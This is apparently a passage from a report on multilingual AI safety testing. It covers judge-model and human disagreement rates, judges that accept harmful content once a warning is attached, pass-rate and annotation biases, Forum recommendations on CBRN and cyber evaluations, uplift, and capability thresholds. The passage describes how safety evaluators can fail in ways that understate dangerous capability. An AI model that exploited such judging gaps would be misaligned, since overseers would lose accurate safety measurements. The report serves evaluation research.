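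A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, then people judged the same responses, and the human verdict counted where the two differed. They differed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common error was that the judge model accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Such errors make the tested model look safer than it is. They aren't simply more frequent in languages with less text, since Japanese had the highest rate.

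Humans judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language was within about 10 to 15% of English. English did worse than some other languages on privacy. Most of the comparisons are based on a single run.

Safety scores are hard to interpret when a model writes a language poorly. One model answered a Telugu question about a person's parentage with incomprehensible Telugu, then switched to English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Such a response gives no harmful help, but it isn't evidence that a safeguard works. If testers counted nonsense as safe, a model would look safest in the languages it writes worst, and it could look less safe as its Telugu improved. The institutes required acceptable responses to be relevant as well as safe, and during the exercise they added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither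 verdict.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise, which tested agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Annotators recorded whether the agent's output was in the language of the task and whether it was comprehensible, separately from whether the agent had acted safely. The institutes also used two judge models instead of one, and translated the instructions to see whether that changed the judges' reasoning.

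The scoring rules distinguish between refusing a harmful task and being unable to do it. When a technical failure made it impossible to tell what the agent would have done, annotators marked the task "not applicable". However, the report's formula for the pass rate divides the number of passes by the total number of tasks. If that total includes the "not applicable" cases, an agent that often has technical failures in Telugu will seem less safe in that language even if it never does anything harmful.

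The annotators could also see the judges' verdicts while making their own. This probably saved time, but it may have biased the annotators towards the judges' verdicts and made the judges look more reliable. Hiding the verdicts for a sample of tasks would show how much difference this made.

### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced hacking. Tests in these areas are mostly in English. The brief advises developers not to rely solely on machine-translated English tests, and to involve people who are both fluent in the language and expert in the subject. Such people are scarce, and the sensitivity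 of the material limits who may translate or grade it.

The Forum also recommends checking judge models in each language and reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as one overall score. It suggests testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure outside English could come from either the model or the filters around it. These recommendations would help testers locate many errors, but the brief does not recommend varying the answer language independently of the question language. A developer could therefore follow it and still mistake a model's weak writing in a language for missing knowledge.

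Its advice on baselines matters most for low-resource languages. The Forum wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without the model

Suppose that English speakers succeed at a difficult technical task 40% of the time using web searches and 60% with a model, while speakers of another language succeed 10% of the time with searches and 45% with the model. These figures are invented, and the brief gives no measurements of its own. The model performs worse in the second language, but its uplift there is larger, at 35 percentage points compared with 20 in English, because those speakers succeed less often with searches. The Forum therefore wants developers to measure what people can find by searching the web in each language.

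### Capability thresholds and service to speakers

Some developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. OpenAI, for example, judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A low score in one language does not justify relaxing such safeguards, because a model that has the ability in English still has it when tested in Hausa.

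The invented model A scores 80 in English, 72 on questions in language L with English answers, and 41 when it must also answer in L. If the threshold were 60, a tester who looked only at the 41 would place the model well below it. Averaging the 80 and the 41 would give 60.5, just above the threshold, and adding another low score would pull the average below it. The score to compare with a threshold is the highest that the model reaches in any combination of question and answer languages.

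English alone may not give that highest score. The Forum warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can do with technical knowledge that exists mainly in other languages. This is plausible because *INCLUDE-2.0* found that the strongest models did better in the original language on facts recorded mainly in local sources. But those questions covered topics such as folk customs, and nobody has shown a similar advantage for knowledge about weapons or hacking. The evidence is a good reason to test in the languages of the relevant technical literature, but it does not suggest that current thresholds are wrong.

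For people who use a model in their own language, the more likely mistake is to expect too much from a high score. For example, a hospital might take Fable 5.2's 98.5% for Yorùbá to mean that the model explains things in Yorùbá nearly as well as in English.

The number of attempts a test allows can cause the same confusion. Claude Opus 4.7's gap on the phone tasks was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. A tester checking for a dangerous ability should allow several attempts, because a determined person can try again. The single-attempt score is a better guide to what an ordinary user will get, because the user can't retry a task after the agent has deleted the wrong contact.
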